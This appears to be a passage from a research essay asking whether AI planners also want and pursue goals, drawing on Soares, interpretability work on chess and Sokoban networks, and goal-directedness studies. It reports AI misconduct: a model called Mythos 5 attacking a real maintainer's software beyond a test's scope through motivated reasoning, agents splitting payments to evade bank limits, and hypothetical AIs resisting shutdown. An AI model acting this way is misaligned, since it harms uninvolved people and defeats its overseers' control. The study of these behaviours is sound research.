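A system that fails these tests may just be weak. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) wrote that language models having few desires and their being bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects of a new kind, were "more-or-less the same fact." He was replying to people who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would admit that language models had turned out to have few desires.

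Soares was using "wanting" in what he called the behaviorist sense. A system wants an outcome if it causes that outcome from many different starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. In an illustration he borrowed from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals. A chess program already shows a little of this kind of wanting, because it steers the board toward checkmate whatever its opponent does.

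Long projects run into surprises that no plan has covered, and a system that switched to a new target after each one would seldom finish. Suppose, for illustration, that a system gets past every obstacle unless it abandons its target, which happens at one obstacle in ten. Its chance of finishing a project with 20 obstacles is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If it abandons its target at only one obstacle in a hundred, the chance is 82 percent. With 100 obstacles, the two figures fall to about 0.003 percent and 37 percent. Anyone who selects systems for finishing long projects will therefore tend to select persistent ones.

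Soares added that the target a system persists toward needn't be the one its makers chose. Early humans wanted food, warmth and friends, though an observer might have thought they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible. Their descendants invented birth control. A machine that excels at removing obstacles but has the wrong target would pass the fourth test, but dangerously, because it would treat people who tried to shut it down as one more obstacle.

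The argument is convincing for systems that carry out long projects themselves, though partly because of how it defines wanting. Wanting in the behaviorist sense is close to passing the first three tests, and Soares himself said the point seemed almost tautological. The argument applies less clearly to a system that only produces a design, because nothing in the outside world interrupts its work halfway through. A later reviewer commenting on the post thought its main insight was correct but obvious, and listed several ways it might not lead to disaster. For example, an AI could want to finish a project but want even more to act with integrity, or people could stay involved in long projects and never build systems that finish them alone.

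Critics objected most to the strength of the claim. Soares had called success at long tasks without wants "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise." One critic described a user who brings each new obstacle to a language model and asks for a way around it. If the model answers well every time, the project gets done, though the model has shown no persistence. The arithmetic above would come out the same whether the model or the user remembers the goal. Success at long tasks therefore requires something to hold on to the goal, but that could be the user rather than the model.

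In the exchange under *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a defender of Soares accepted part of this and described wanting as a spectrum. The defender thought that language models already want things when they have suitable training and prompts, especially when they run inside a program that keeps prompting them to take the next step.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and put more weight on training. Developers reward systems for succeeding at hard tasks. Looking for ways around obstacles and refusing to settle for failure both help a system succeed, so training strengthens these habits whether or not anyone intended it to. Yudkowsky and Soares treat tenacity more as a property of winning moves than of a mind.

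This argument is better than the one from definitions because it gives a cause and implies that more training on long tasks will produce more persistent systems. But it doesn't rule out the critics' view. If tenacity is a property of winning moves, it can be written into a plan, like the instructions for dealing with unforeseen rivals in Soares's plan for founding a company. A planner could learn to write tenacious plans without acting tenaciously itself. Training that rewards a system for completing projects would make that less likely, while training that rewards it only for good answers might not.

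### Where does the system end?

One LessWrong commenter used the example of a calculator to argue that a part needn't have the goals of the whole. A calculator can be built into a larger system that pursues some aim in the world, such as a program that trades shares. The whole system has a goal, but the calculator considered on its own is still plainly a tool, because nothing outside the calculation affects what it returns for 7 × 8.

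The commenter proposed two conditions for being a tool in this sense. No useful description of the system should give it unconditional preferences about the outside world, and a random sample of its behavior should have a negligible chance of being a powerful optimizer that resists correction. An idle rock meets both conditions, so they aren't enough to make a tool useful. The commenter thought that most language models trained only to predict varied text come close to meeting them. A user can still build an agent out of such a model, sometimes with only a prompt, without changing the model itself.

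The calculator is an easy case because arithmetic contributes little to deciding where the larger machine goes. A planner may contribute nearly everything to such a decision. When a person carries out a planner's instructions, the two together can pass all four tests, and it is less clear which of them has the goal. One way to find out is to change one part and see what happens to the rest. Suppose the founder who uses a machine's plan to build a company works with the machine in one of two ways.

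In the first case, the founder takes each setback to the planner as a new question. When a rival cuts its prices, for example, the founder asks what to do and then decides whether to do it. The goal here is the founder's, because the company would carry on if somebody erased the planner's memory every night, but everything would stop if the founder lost interest.

In the second, the planner stores the goal, follows the news and sends the founder a list of tasks every morning, which the founder completes without asking why. Replacing the founder with another obedient person would not change the company's direction, but changing the goal in the planner's memory would. The founder does the job of the motors in a self-driving car. The planner keeps the goal and tries again when blocked, although it acts only through the founder.

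So a system isn't a tool merely because a human carries out its plan. Karnofsky's proposal fits the first arrangement, and Yudkowsky's example of a person who retypes DNA sequences into an email fits the second. A user who began approving every report without reading it would move from the first toward the second, even if nobody had changed the software.

Research on teamwork suggests another way to tell a partner from an instrument. Levesque and colleagues describe two drivers, A and B, who set off together with A leading the way to B's home. Each intends to do his part. If A realizes that he doesn't know the way, he has to give up his intention to lead, but nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. A joint commitment would also require whoever discovers that the goal is impossible, or that they have already reached it, to have the goal of letting the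 other know.

The program that plans one route has no such commitment to its driver. It doesn't detect when the airport closes, and it wouldn't alert the driver if it did. An app that warns the driver comes closer, though a simple rule could produce the warning. Even if the driver and phone form a system that reaches airports, they may not be partners in getting there.

A harmful company does the same damage wherever its goal is stored, but people who want to stop or redirect it need to know which part to change. In the first arrangement, they can talk to the founder. In the second, persuading the founder achieves little if someone else will take over the morning list.

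### Do language models have desires?

A language model is hard to classify because the same network can suggest a plan, criticize it and, inside a program that runs its commands, carry it out. Philosophers who have asked whether such systems have desires have reached different answers for different setups.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini considered language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and a way to act on its plans. They argued that some of these agents have beliefs and desires on the leading theories, because the program stores goals as text and those goals guide what it does next. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein examined the language model itself. They found good reasons to think that it represents the world internally, but inconclusive evidence that it has the stable dispositions to act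 that desire also requires. The case for desire is thus stronger for the agent than for the model inside it, as the calculator comparison would lead us to expect.

A model's readiness to take any side is evidence that it doesn't want the outcomes it plans for. It will help one user sell a house for as much as possible and the next user buy the same house for as little as possible, much as the lawyer could have worked for the prosecution. It might still have a steady desire to do whatever the current user asks. In the debate over Soares's post, one participant compared this to an employee who cares only about the current task, while a manager with longer-term aims keeps assigning new ones. Another agreed that such an AI would be very safe, but said it would still want whatever it was prompted to want.

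On Schroeder's theory, a model could have desires during training and none afterward, because developers use reward to adjust it during training and usually stop before people use it. Even during training, it isn't clear that the model's own representations drive the learning, since the reward often comes from a separate program.

The two participants in the debate about prompts mostly agree about what the model will do but differ over whether to call it wanting. For safety, that matters less than how firmly the model holds a goal once it has one. For example, if a user cancels a half-finished job, a model that wants only what its current instructions specify would stop, while one that had come to want the job done might look for a way to finish it.

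## Do trained AI systems keep planning, judging and pursuing apart?

Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a neural network without labeling any of them as a plan or a goal, so researchers need separate experiments to detect planning, judging and pursuing. A network plans if it works out where a series of future actions would lead, and it judges if it rates one option above another. Whether it pursues a goal depends on the four tests for pursuit, such as whether it tries again when blocked.

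### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has two parts. A neural network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, and a conventional search program uses these probabilities to decide which continuations to explore. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program and asked whether it had learned to look ahead or had learned only rules of thumb, such as attacking two pieces at once.

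Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. Each solution was at least three moves long, counting the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The network processes a position in 15 layers, and each layer has a set of numbers, called activations, for every square on the board. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this changed the network's answer, the answer must have depended on information stored at that square.

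The square where the player's *next* move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, no other square had an effect greater than the equivalent of a fall from 50 percent to about 37 percent.

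Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small program that makes predictions from a network's activations, and it identified the player's next move with 92 percent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and analyzes more than one line of play, though this varies a lot with the position.

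These experiments measure planning and show that it affects which move the network recommends. They don't test whether the network pursues a win. The network receives one position, returns its probabilities and stops, much like a phone that displays a route.

### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. One bad push can make a level impossible to finish, so planning helps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Its designers gave the network no planning procedure or explicit model of how the game works.

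Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in this network would consist of predictions about individual squares, such as whether the network would later push a box off a square and in which direction. They let the network play 3,000 levels, recorded what it did, and trained probes to predict those later events from its earlier activations. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that wouldn't work and formed a longer one. Its plans improved when the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level.

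A probe can detect information that a network contains but never uses. To check for this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's activations by adding the pattern their probe associated with "never" to squares on the short route, and by adding a pattern that pointed toward the long route.

| What the researchers tried to redirect | Success with patterns from trained probes | Success with random patterns |
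|---|---|---|
| The network's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Changing the plan usually changed the behavior, so the plan helped control what the network did. The researchers renewed part of their change at every step, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would have kept the new plan without that renewal.

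### A winning move that the network doesn't play

The Sokoban network mostly does what it plans, but a network can find a good plan and do something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, went back to Leela's network and worked out which move it would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some middle layer but no longer did at the last one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", nearly half of which have solutions that end in checkmate.

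The earlier tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, so the network was still planning. It also seemed to judge the positions correctly. Leela's network has a second output that estimates who will win from a position. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the player's chances higher after the winning move than after the move the network preferred.

Sandmann and colleagues traced much of the problem to a preference for safe moves. Most of the winning moves began or led to a sacrifice, but the later layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's own king. When the researchers adjusted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The training objective didn't cause the problem, since it would have assigned an average of 93 percent of the weight to the winning move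 in these positions.

This is good evidence that planning, judging and choosing can diverge inside a single trained network. But the conflict between the two outputs is less strange than it sounds, because the researchers got the estimates by giving the network the positions that would follow each move, and it doesn't have those positions when it chooses. Leela's search program does evaluate them, and with enough search the complete engine finds the winning moves.

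### How fully does a model use its abilities?

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and they measure it like this:

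goal-directedness = (actual result − result of acting at random) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of acting at random)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10 percent, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. Suppose that picking blocks at random gives an average tower of 15 centimeters, and two models both build towers that average 16 centimeters. The first is good at measuring and could have reached 17, so its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. The second is worse at measuring and could only have reached 16, so it scores 1 for doing as well as it could, even though its towers are no taller.

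Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing each ability separately. For example, they asked the model to find the height of a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that well throughout the larger task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, even with only three to five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but didn't close the gap between its abilities and its performance.

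This measures pursuing, and one of the additional tests comes close to the everyday meaning of the word. A model builds a tower out of 15 blocks, the tower falls, and the model can either give up or start again. The models that scored higher on the main tasks were generally the ones that rebuilt the tower, although Google's Gemini models didn't fit this pattern.

The score covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model that measures each block only once could be pursuing brevity instead. The method also assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks. If it doesn't, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and give it too high a score for goal-directedness.

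A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), combined behavioral tests with probes. Its agent coped well with changes that didn't make a task harder and with tasks that required reaching one goal on the way to another. But goal-like cues irrelevant to the task affected its behavior. Someone observing only that behavior might have inferred the wrong goal or underestimated the agent's commitment to the right one.

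### Knowing the better action and taking another

In the block-building experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Other researchers have directly studied this kind of gap between a model's stated judgment and its actions.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a row of buttons that paid out varying rewards. A "greedy" player, who always presses the button with the best average so far, may never discover a better one. A standard formula avoids this by adding a bonus for rarely tried buttons. If red has averaged 0.5 over 20 presses and blue paid 0.4 on its only press, the bonus can put blue ahead. The models reasoned correctly about what to do 87 percent of the time, but even when their reasoning was correct, 64 percent of their actions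 were greedy. Further training on the rewards narrowed this gap between reasoning and action.

*PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test, with three options, on a small model with about seven billion parameters. When the model correctly identified the best option, it chose that option 41.6 percent of the time. This rose to 50.3 percent after training meant to make it better at reading research papers. However, the original model identified the best option in only 13.7 percent of steps, so these percentages come from a model that did poorly on the task overall.

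Both studies compare judging with acting, and they give little support to the idea that the models were pursuing some other goal. A small model may write out the right calculation and then act on a simpler habit, as Leela's network does when it plays a safe move.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure judgement without relying on what a model writes. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. They used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was, and used its past choices to estimate how much it valued each position. Based on these estimates, they calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. Reasoning brought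 the model's actions closer to its estimated preferences, even though its location was harder to read with probes afterward.

Those preferences are rough estimates. After the model had reasoned, they predicted only 45 percent of its moves in unfamiliar positions, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four directions. Before it reasoned, they did barely better than guessing. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the estimates. The researchers also inferred the preferences from the model's actions, so the estimates aren't a fully independent measure of its judgement.

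Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model as it reasoned and made it choose a direction immediately. Its choice typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model announced a decision in writing, its choice had nearly always settled already, usually several hundred tokens (words or parts of words) earlier, so the announcement may have come too late to affect the decision. But the reasoning as a whole did affect the choice. When the researchers replaced it with reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice tended to follow the new text.

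### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

A much more serious gap between judging and acting appeared in July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model tried to compromise software belonging to a real person uninvolved in the test. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had given it internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general-release models.

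In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had treated the software's maintainer as a character in the exercise. The model may simply have been mistaken about the facts, and might have stopped if it had known better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

Models working on long tasks keep a summary of what they have done. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. Starting from the same summary, they either let the model continue its task or asked it questions about the situation. A simulator produced the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

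With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, though AISI still found those three concerning.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even when, if asked, they answered that an attack would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, which may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested on whether it would behave as intended.

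The results don't establish that Mythos 5 knew the attack was wrong and did it anyway, because the researchers asked their questions in a separate run, and the question itself may have produced the judgement. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may never have considered the researchers' question. This would still be a failure, but more a failure of attention than of overruling a judgement it had already made.

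Some evidence also suggests that the task affected the judgement. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than the other models when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every such argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. The model also became more likely to give this answer as it worked on the task. They called this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete assigned tasks, but said their evidence about the cause was indirect.

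Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI depends on the user getting an honest account of the plan. If working toward a goal biases a model's description of the situation, asking the same model whether its plan is safe may not help much, even if nobody programmed it to choose its words for their effect.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at a security task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outside party in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent. The other six models ranged from 0 to 8 percent. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while several other models mainly cited harm or the limits of the task. The 60 percent figure is evidence of pursuit as well as of a gap in judgement, because the model kept the goal after earlier failures and looked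 for another way to reach it. METR's investigation of a different test had also found agents exceeding their authority, but it did not compare what a model does with what it says when asked.

The results are harder to interpret because the tests were simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better alignment.

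### Proposing a plan compared with carrying it out

All of these language models were acting, or at least choosing actions, when researchers measured the gap. Comparing the same model when it can only propose a plan and when it can carry the plan out would be more useful for finding out whether a planner is also pursuing its goal.

The closest comparison is by Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They asked two older open-weight models to transfer money in a simulated bank that banned single payments above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. The requests and rules were the same in both conditions, but in one the models could only write a reply, and in the other they also had a tool for making payments. The table gives the share of cases in which a model recommended breaking the rules in its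 reply, or attempted or made a forbidden payment with the tool.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1, reply only | Llama 3.1, with tools | Mistral 7B, reply only | Mistral 7B, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, a user asked for a transfer of $2,000 and called it an internal correction. The model refused because of the limit when it had no tools, but made two payments of $1,000 when it had them. Yu and colleagues concluded that access to tools is a primary cause of unsafe behavior, and their abstract says both models complied perfectly when limited to text. Their figures for Mistral contradict this, and in emergencies access to the tool did not change Mistral's compliance rate.

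When the simulated bank blocked forbidden payments, the model first tried to send the full $2,000. The two versions of the bank should have looked the same until a payment failed, and the researchers had set the models to answer without randomness, so it isn't clear why the model's first step differed between them.

Even if the results hold up, the study only compares refusing a request with acting on it. Neither model had to write a plan for somebody else to carry out. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety test for agents that act in physical settings, separates planning from acting. Each model writes a complete plan, which a program then executes and checks for hazards. In preliminary trials, letting models alternate between planning and acting brought no significant improvement. This is some evidence that a model can plan these tasks about as well without acting along the way, but it measures the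 quality of the plans, not whether the model cares what happens to them.

No published experiment appears to have fully compared planning, judging and pursuing in a trained model. Researchers could give a model a hard task, ask only for a plan, and then either reject the plan or leave the model an unannounced way to carry it out. A model that was only planning would move on to the next question, while one pursuing the outcome might describe the rejected plan again in more attractive terms or start carrying it out without permission.

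The result would still depend on how developers trained the model. Mythos 5 is a poor stand-in for a system that has only learned to propose plans, because its developer built it to complete long tasks. A fairer test would be to train two otherwise identical networks, rewarding one for good plans and the other for finished tasks, and then give both the means to act. Sokoban would be an easy place to start, because researchers can already read a network's plan in that game and check whether the network follows it.
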